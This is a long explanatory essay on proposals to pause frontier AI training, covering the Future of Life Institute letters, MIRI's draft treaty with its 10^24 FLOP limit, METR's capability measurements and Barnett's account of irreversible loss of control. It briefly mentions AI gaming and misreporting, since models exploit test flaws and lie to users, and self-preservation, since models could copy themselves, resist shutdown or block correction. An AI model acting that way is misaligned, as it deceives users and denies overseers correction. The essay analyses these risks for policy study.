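# Pausing frontier AI until its risks are understood: the argument from caution, the low compute limit and the objections

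## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and who has called for one

A pause on frontier AI would halt the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field in March 2023 but is now far behind. Most proposals for a pause would leave existing models in use and let most AI research continue. Supporters think that some future model could be catastrophically dangerous and that nobody can yet say which one. Opponents doubt that rivals would observe a halt, and many think researchers will learn to make the models safe by building them.

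### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start with one very large training run, called pretraining. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers don't write the resulting abilities into the model, so developers find out what a new model can do mainly by testing it once it exists, and a good part of the dispute over pausing comes from this.

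Developers then train the same model further, a stage called post-training. They train it first on examples of good answers, then by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as a program that runs correctly. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks, and it can add a lot of ability with much less computation than the first run took.

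Most pause proposals would stop some training but allow inference. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and inference about 2. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training text of 10 trillion tokens:

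6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A thousand-token answer from the finished model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much arithmetic as 30 billion answers. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed it would produce the answer in a fifth of a second but would need about 190 years for the training run. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months, and few organisations can assemble that many. Training compute is an attractive basis for a rule mainly because the runs are large and few organisations can afford them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, reports in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

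More compute generally yields a more capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. But better methods and better data also improve capability, so a developer can reach the same level with fewer FLOP. If, purely for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer held to 10^24 FLOP could reach after three years what had once taken 8 × 10^24. A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more capable models over time unless somebody lowers it or slows the research.

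### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than matching a skilled professional, and much higher than beating everybody in a single field, as chess programs have done for decades. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within the coming decade. The preamble defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement of the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most". A ban that used "most" would apply sooner. Neither definition would help an inspector recognise a superintelligence before someone had built it, which is one reason people who want to prevent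 one tend to propose limits on something they can count, such as FLOP.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers reward behaviour, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour on the training examples. A model rewarded when its programs pass some tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to get bad programs past the tests, and its developers might notice the difference only in a situation they never tried. They can usually catch such a fault in a weak model and retrain it. The fear is that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could keep them from correcting it, because it would be more capable than they are. Misuse is a separate problem, because a model that does what its user intends will also help a user who wants a weapon. In remarks that Hardin quotes, Yoshua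 Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, asks for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use".

### The range of proposals

People use "pause" for several different policies. They run roughly from the strictest to the loosest as follows.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would stay allowed | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of open length | Training above a compute limit, or all work towards superintelligence | Existing models, smaller models, specialised tools such as medical diagnosis | When stated criteria are met |
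| Fixed short pause | Training of models above a stated level | Existing models and all work below that level | On a set date, unless someone extends it |
| Conditional pause | Nothing at first; after a stated warning sign, further training or release | Everything until the sign appears | When developers have dealt with the danger |
| Pacing | Advances that outrun safety work | New frontier models, at a slower rate | No general halt, so nothing to lift |

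A precautionary pause is a halt of no fixed length that governments adopt before anyone has shown harm and keep until people understand the risks well enough to go on. It differs from a conditional pause mainly in timing, since both lead to a halt if the danger is real. But a conditional pause works only if someone detects the danger in time and developers can then stop at short notice. Supporters of a conditional pause answer that they learn something from each round of testing, which they would not from an early halt.

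The order of the bottom two rows is debatable, because pacing changes what companies do today, while a conditional pause may never change anything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the best-known case for pacing in a September 2026 essay, reprinted in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and expected progress to still seem fast. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines his second essay, from November, whose proposals for legislation include outside testing and auditing, employee-level access for evaluators, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

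One person can hold more than one of these positions. In the November essay Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", then added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He thus favors pacing but would accept a pause if Anthropic changed its mind, a condition nobody has tied to a test result. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland would instead start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the negotiation fails, as slowly as the competition permits.

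### From the 2023 letter to the debate of 2026

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public came on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's staff drafted the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The letter drew 31,810 signatures.

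The letter defined its threshold by naming a product and gave no number. In its answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute, but did not say how much. It said that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market would continue. As a precedent, it cited biologists' halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) before the Asilomar conference of 1975 set rules for resuming them.

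The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that the rules and institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so by its own account the pause would have ended before they were ready. It hoped that competing companies would stop long enough to coordinate, and that the letter would build political will for the rest of the work.

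Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, and the 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP are evidence that the companies did not stop. But the letter drew intense public attention. Within days, a US policy centre asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics.

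On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new, much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". These two conditions took the place of a date. The signatories were a more mixed group than in 2023. They included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hardin reports that in a US poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The pollster's client was campaigning for the ban,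 so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The statement had about 65,000 signatures by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The institute's list of open letters now gives 134,015, but the statement's website gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The larger figure may be more recent, or it may include petitions that the smaller one leaves out.

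How much the prohibition would stop today is debatable, because it covers only superintelligence. A company could train a model larger than any before it and claim, with some plausibility, that the model is not superintelligent. Russell described the proposal as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". The proposal also does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how much public support counts as strong. MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4's training had used more than ten times that amount.

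During 2026 the question moved from open letters into the politics of the industry. In March a broad coalition adopted both of the statement's conditions in its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also rules out AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown (Stop the Race to Replace Humans, *Say No To Reckless AI*). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was considering a slowdown,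 according to Gibson.

Governments were less united, and White described mixed reactions among policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Later in September, world leaders discussed the race to superintelligence at the United Nations. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures to follow. In a public petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* campaign, led by popular online video makers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

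Outright pauses also returned to the debate. On a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a halt to frontier training. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced a delay in training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

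The people in this argument disagree about dates, thresholds and treaties, but most of all about whether developers must prove that a model is safe or critics must prove that it is dangerous. The 2023 signatories wanted powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", with more confidence required as the possible effects grow. Under that rule, a developer who cannot show that the next model is safe must not train it. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and would stop if he came to believe otherwise, so training would continue, even if more slowly, until there was evidence of danger. Much of this disagreement would disappear if anyone could say at which model the danger begins, since few people on either side want to train past that point. But nobody can prove that the next models are safe or that they are dangerous, so whichever side has to supply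 the proof will lose the argument for now.

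## The case for stopping until the risks are understood

Supporters of a halt treat this uncertainty as a reason to stop now because stopping too late, unlike stopping too early, may be a permanent mistake.

1. No method predicts at what point AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.
2. Stopping too late may be irreversible, while stopping too early costs delayed benefits.
3. The danger may show only after a point of no return, meaning a development after which governments could no longer restrain AI even if they wished to.
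4. So the default is to stop, and to go on only when people understand the risks well enough.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If developers could predict where the danger begins, they could train up to that point and stop. If stopping too late were as easy to correct as stopping too early, not knowing where the danger begins would be no reason to prefer either mistake. And if warning signs always came in time, a conditional pause would give the same protection with fewer drawbacks.

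In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver cannot see the edge but gets closer every second, and should perhaps brake. Scher offered this as the reason for stopping now or "pretty soon". The analogy assumes that there is a cliff and leaves out any reason for making the journey. It is more useful for showing that stopping takes time. MIRI's proposed treaty would need an agreement between the United States and China, a count of the world's AI chips and inspectors in data centres. Governments that waited until the danger was clear before starting on these would probably be too late.

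MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It is fairly sure the danger exists and unsure only how far AI can advance before reaching it. The argument from caution requires much less certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, also makes the case on the assumption that the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. Its evidence for taking the danger seriously is that developers have not solved much easier problems. Despite their efforts, users can still get round a model's safeguards by rewording requests, and models still exploit flaws in their tests and lie to users. These failures show that developers have imperfect control over current models, but not how a superintelligence would behave. The paper presents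 its reasons as intuitions, not as a full defence.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They say governments should therefore set conservative limits. They add that waiting makes a later halt harder to enforce, because AI chips spread to more places every year. Large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but states may build them as they come to see what superintelligence would mean for their power. Most importantly, the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

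Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would do more than delay AI development. It would also give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. The halt might last decades. They still prefer it because they think racing to superintelligence carries greater risks, including a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Their argument requires that society could recover from the losses caused by a halt but not from the worst outcome of racing.

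### Can anyone predict where the danger begins?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how fast they improve. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

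A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the trend held, models would complete tasks that take a full working month, about 160 hours, some nine months after reaching 27 hours. A critic of the first premise could fairly cite this trend as a method of prediction, but it predicts only the length of the tasks models can complete. Nobody has shown how long those tasks must be before a model can cause a catastrophe, so the trend can't be used to predict when models would become dangerous or to decide which model to stop at.

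The measurements are also becoming less precise as the models improve. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, this already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it, and had only guessed how long a human would need for many of the long ones. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and it is hard to say whether the January forecast was wrong.

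In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

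A much larger gap separates test tasks from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling time, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, and Naam finds that it is growing. If Naam is right, the danger threshold is probably further off than the charts suggest, which makes an immediate stop less urgent. The gap also supports the first premise, since measures that disagree by a factor of 30 or more can hardly locate that threshold.

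Some AI abilities lag well behind coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Developers can train models hard on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but it may take months to confirm that a research direction was a good choice. AI may need this kind of judgment to run AI research without people, and testers find it the hardest ability to score.

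MIRI's researchers worry especially about AI that speeds up AI research, because it could quickly lead to dangerous systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look that outsiders have published. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even with unusual access, METR could therefore say that research is speeding up but could not narrow down by how much, and outsiders cannot check most of its reasons.

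This evidence supports the first premise if the premise means that no reliable method exists, but not the stronger claim that testing reveals nothing. A regulator who read these reports would learn that the models are improving quickly and that AI has begun to contribute to that improvement.

### Why nobody can recall a dangerous model

A carmaker can recall a faulty car because the car is in one place and its owner cannot duplicate it, but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The weights of the largest open models (those whose developers publish the weights) take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, MIRI, 2026) explains why this makes it so hard to correct the mistake of stopping too late.

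The trouble starts during training, because many copies of the model exist before anybody has tested the finished version. The thousands of chips used for training hold many copies of the weights at once, and developers also save intermediate versions, called checkpoints.

Suppose tests then reveal a catastrophic danger and the developer deletes every copy of the model. Rival governments could not confirm this, because an inspector can watch somebody erase a file but cannot establish that nobody copied it beforehand. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help only partly, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer owns the chips and could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

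A surviving copy of a frontier model is easy to use because a cluster of only a few chips can run it, even though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000. Inspectors can enforce a ban on training by watching the sites that hold thousands of chips, but to enforce a ban on using a particular model, they would need to watch almost anyone with a small cluster. The problem is worse if the model can do AI research, because people could then use it to find training methods that need less computation, without doing a large training run themselves.

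It would be worse if the weights were published or stolen, because thousands of people might download them, and a model able to act without human help might copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report that explored extreme responses to such a system, including disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

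The argument is strongest for weights that have leaked and for agreements between states that distrust each other. It is weaker for a model that has never left one well-guarded company. A government that trusts the company could order it to stop running the model, and the order might work. But the government would have to watch the company from then on, and it could not easily convince a rival power that the model was gone.

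### Barnett's fifteen ways to lose the option

The spread of a dangerous model is one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett identifies fifteen such "pathways" and judges how far governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | None | Existing chips become untraceable; new chip production becomes untraceable | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
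| Force of the training limit | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI, or longer running of models, make large training runs less necessary | Developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can act on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI and supports it; power spreads to more states, or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the will to enforce the rules |

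The first column contains nothing political, because a government can change its mind about matters such as inspections, while researchers can't forget a better training method. Some pathways also lead to others or make them worse. By Barnett's count, eight can lead directly to another pathway, the development of a dangerous model. Untraceable chips make every improvement in algorithms more worrying, because more people could use it unobserved. Barnett sorted the pathways by judgment rather than measurement, and some entries are debatable. A war between the United States and China, for example, might rule out an agreement until the war and its aftermath were over, even if governments could otherwise change course easily.

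Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition, so his plan would let people keep using the models they have. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes that assumption less certain. It is unclear how much help counts as substantial, and on a strict reading the industry's current models may be close to meeting the definition or may already meet it.

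Barnett claims that there is no reliable warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. The danger of a model that automates research may also be less obvious than that of a model that can design a weapon, so developers with a strong incentive to build it would be less aware of the risk. For these reasons, Barnett advises governments to act early.

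### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The possibility of irreversible harm is a weak reason to pause if the harm is extremely unlikely. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% that same year. In a 2023 interview, Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. Scher and colleagues, who collect these figures, report that many experts think the chance of extinction is around 10%.

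These estimates are opinions about slightly different events, so averaging them makes no sense. Most of the researchers surveyed gave less than 10%, and all the figures predate the models of 2026. A high estimate does not settle the policy either. Amodei's range includes the figure that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, but he opposes a pause.

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. They write that the nuclear industry and many other fields take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is roughly right. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guideline for a large early release of radiation is about one chance in 100,000 per reactor per year, or 0.04% over 40 years of operation. A 10% chance is 250 times higher.

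However, nuclear engineers calculate their figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from decades of operating records, and no such records exist for superintelligence. The 10% also covers the whole course of AI development, while a decision to halt now concerns the next few models. If the risk were spread evenly over ten generations of models, each would carry about 1%, which is still 25 times the reactor figure. If nearly all of it came with the last generation, the next model might be safe. Supporters of a pause reply that nobody can tell which generation is the last, which again relies on the first premise. The comparison is perhaps more useful as a precedent for the burden of proof, because a company must satisfy the regulator that its reactor is safe before running it.

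### Other reasons for a halt

People who want a halt differ in how much weight they put on misaligned superintelligence. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The requirement for democratic control could justify a halt even if researchers solved alignment, since an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever owned it.

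Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, has argued since 2022 that it can be misleading to think of AI development as an arms race. If the technology is likely to kill the winner along with everyone else, a country or company has a selfish reason not to race. Scher makes the same point about treaties, contrasting nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would destroy its owner too. This reasoning persuades only people who already believe the danger is large.

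Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy would take power from people instead of giving it to them. He wants companies to build more limited tools, which he thinks could supply most of the benefits. If so, a halt would sacrifice much less than a general delay of AI would. In earlier work, Hendrycks stresses competition. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may outdo those that hold back, so people could lose control gradually, even if testing would not have identified any single model as dangerous. On that view, understanding individual models better would not be enough to justify ending a pause.

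### Halting now, or building the means to halt later

The argument from caution can support the conclusion that governments should halt frontier training now, or that they should let it continue while they build the means to halt it later.

Barnett's recommendations belong to the second. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres. He also wants them to keep chip production concentrated and fund research on ways to tell training from inference. He also thinks companies should have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, perhaps to on-site inspectors, and that the United States and China should begin to share information. Barnett writes that these measures "do not constitute a halt on AI development", and thinks they would cost relatively little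 today.

People who reject a halt can accept much of this list. Barnett points out that a government needs largely the same machinery to slow AI or require certain safety techniques as it does to stop AI. Governments that accept weaker assurance, such as company reports or liability in court, would have less need for it.

MIRI treats the two conclusions as stages of one plan. In its outline, both countries first start tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Finally, they negotiate binding limits and invite other countries to join. MIRI expects an alarming accident, public pressure or a better understanding among politicians to make the countries willing to act.

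Anyone who goes no further than the second conclusion must say when governments would use the power to halt development that they had built. If no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return, they could have that power and still not know when to use it. Barnett wants governments to track capabilities, which makes sense only if imperfect signs are worth having. But most of his recommendations concern chips and diplomacy, where he thinks governments could still reverse a failure, though often with difficulty. The five pathways he rates in his table as almost impossible to reverse are improving algorithms, new kinds of AI and the three that involve dangerous models. All five would remain possible while companies continued to train models, and better reporting would at most give governments some warning. His analysis therefore supports an early halt more strongly than his recommendations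 do. But governments that declared a halt tomorrow would have few ways to check compliance, and would need to start on his recommendations at once.

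## Why the proposed limit on training compute is so low

Any halt needs a rule for which training runs are forbidden. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much compute. MIRI's researchers did not believe that even the models from those runs were dangerous in the way that worried them, so they had to explain why the limit should be so much lower.

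### What the draft would ban and what it would allow

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, count any process that adjusts a model's weights as training. Their rules are stricter for larger runs. The last column below shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without declaring it.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
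| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

Before starting a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

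Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a site they had declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Larger clusters would still belong to their owners, who could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, whatever its size. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but think governments could stop anyone from changing them much, so they set the limit on post-training at a tenth of the limit on training new models.

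Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so 10^23 FLOP would train a model of 100 billion weights on about 170 billion more tokens. That should be enough to bring its knowledge up to date. It is probably too little for a bigger change, such as turning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Estimated training compute is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, so the extra training probably took several times the proposed limit.

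The agency could grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It could also revise the limits, and its director could change them at once if delay would be a security risk. After thirty days, such an immediate change would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

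### Why the limit counts compute and not capability

MIRI explains its choice of figures in a companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would rather limit capabilities directly, since they are what makes a model dangerous. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer could also break a capability limit by accident. With a compute limit, the developer can multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens to check whether a run is legal before starting it.

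Outsiders can also check how much compute was used. If inspectors know that a site holds 1,000 H100s and has run them for ten days, they know it performed at most about 9 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision. No comparable upper bound exists for what a model has learned. The limit would also affect few people, because a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars when MIRI wrote.

Much of the case for using compute is that other measures do worse on these tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the alternatives that researchers have suggested. The number of weights in a model rises with training compute but is harder to monitor. The quality of training data has no standard measure, and training methods are hard to quantify. PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its own threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict and that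 the rule may be hard to enforce.

MIRI admits that compute tracks capability only roughly, because data and methods matter too. The effect of compute is fairly well understood in pretraining, but much less so in post-training or at inference, where a model can often do better on a hard question by working on it longer. The draft sets a separate limit for post-training but none for inference.

Researchers also disagree about how to count compute. Some would count only pretraining, while others would include later training and even running the model. The draft converts all operations to their 16-bit equivalent or takes the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the count by switching number formats. An earlier treaty proposal counted 32-bit operations. MIRI accepts that the definitions need more work.

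How much these weaknesses matter depends on what happens to a model that crosses the line. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. MIRI's 10^22 line works this way, because inspectors then look at the code, the data and the model. Its 10^24 line would instead ban larger runs outside the exemptions, whatever their test results, so errors in the proxy would go uncorrected.

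Arms-control negotiators have often capped something they could measure because the danger was harder to define. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty and point out that numerical caps prevent disputes over definitions. They also found precedents for a cap below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. Under the START treaty of 1991, each superpower had to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to delete a model, so it is milder in that respect.

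These precedents show that governments will sometimes accept such caps but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that a cap on training would work. The naval treaty also points to a possible problem. Navies built cruisers up to its 10,000-ton limit and fitted as much fighting power into them as they could, and AI developers would have the same incentive to get more out of 10^24 FLOP.

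### MIRI's reasons for choosing a low figure

MIRI says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself.

It might seem that scaling laws could supply the answer. These are formulas that companies fit to small training runs and then use to predict the results of a large one. The best-known ones, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, predict a model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Roughly,

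loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%.

Nobody knows what an 11% lower loss means for a model's ability to design a weapon or direct a research project. A forecaster would first have to show that the loss predicts scores on some test of ability, and then that those scores predict what the model can do in the world. MIRI considers the second step notoriously difficult. The formulas also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, but both are now improving fast. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt really stopped progress in both. If so, governments could choose a much better limit some years into a halt than at its start, which is a reason to make the first limit easy to revise.

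Someone who has no idea where the danger begins has no more reason to choose a limit of 10^24 than 10^26. To justify the lower number, MIRI must also argue that the danger may be near and that setting the limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low.

As evidence that the danger may be near, MIRI noted that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up the companies' own research, and OpenAI planned to have a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". METR's assessment of Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence that AI is speeding up research. If frontier models are close to a dangerous ability, even a modest advance could reach it, so the limit should keep new models less capable than those at the frontier.

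But the same evidence makes the draft's assumption that existing models are safe to keep less certain, and changing the FLOP limit can't fix this. A limit on new training protects people less the closer existing models already are to being dangerous.

MIRI relies on the argument from caution, including the analogy of the driver in fog, to conclude that setting the limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. It hopes that the dangerous level lies above the best existing models, but it does not know how far above, so it recommends staying below them. It does not want to hold AI below today's level for its own sake, as someone worried about jobs might.

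### The buffer for progress before the limit takes effect

A limit that looked strict in November 2025 would be looser by the time governments adopted it. MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years 10^24 FLOP buys what

r^t × 10^24 FLOP

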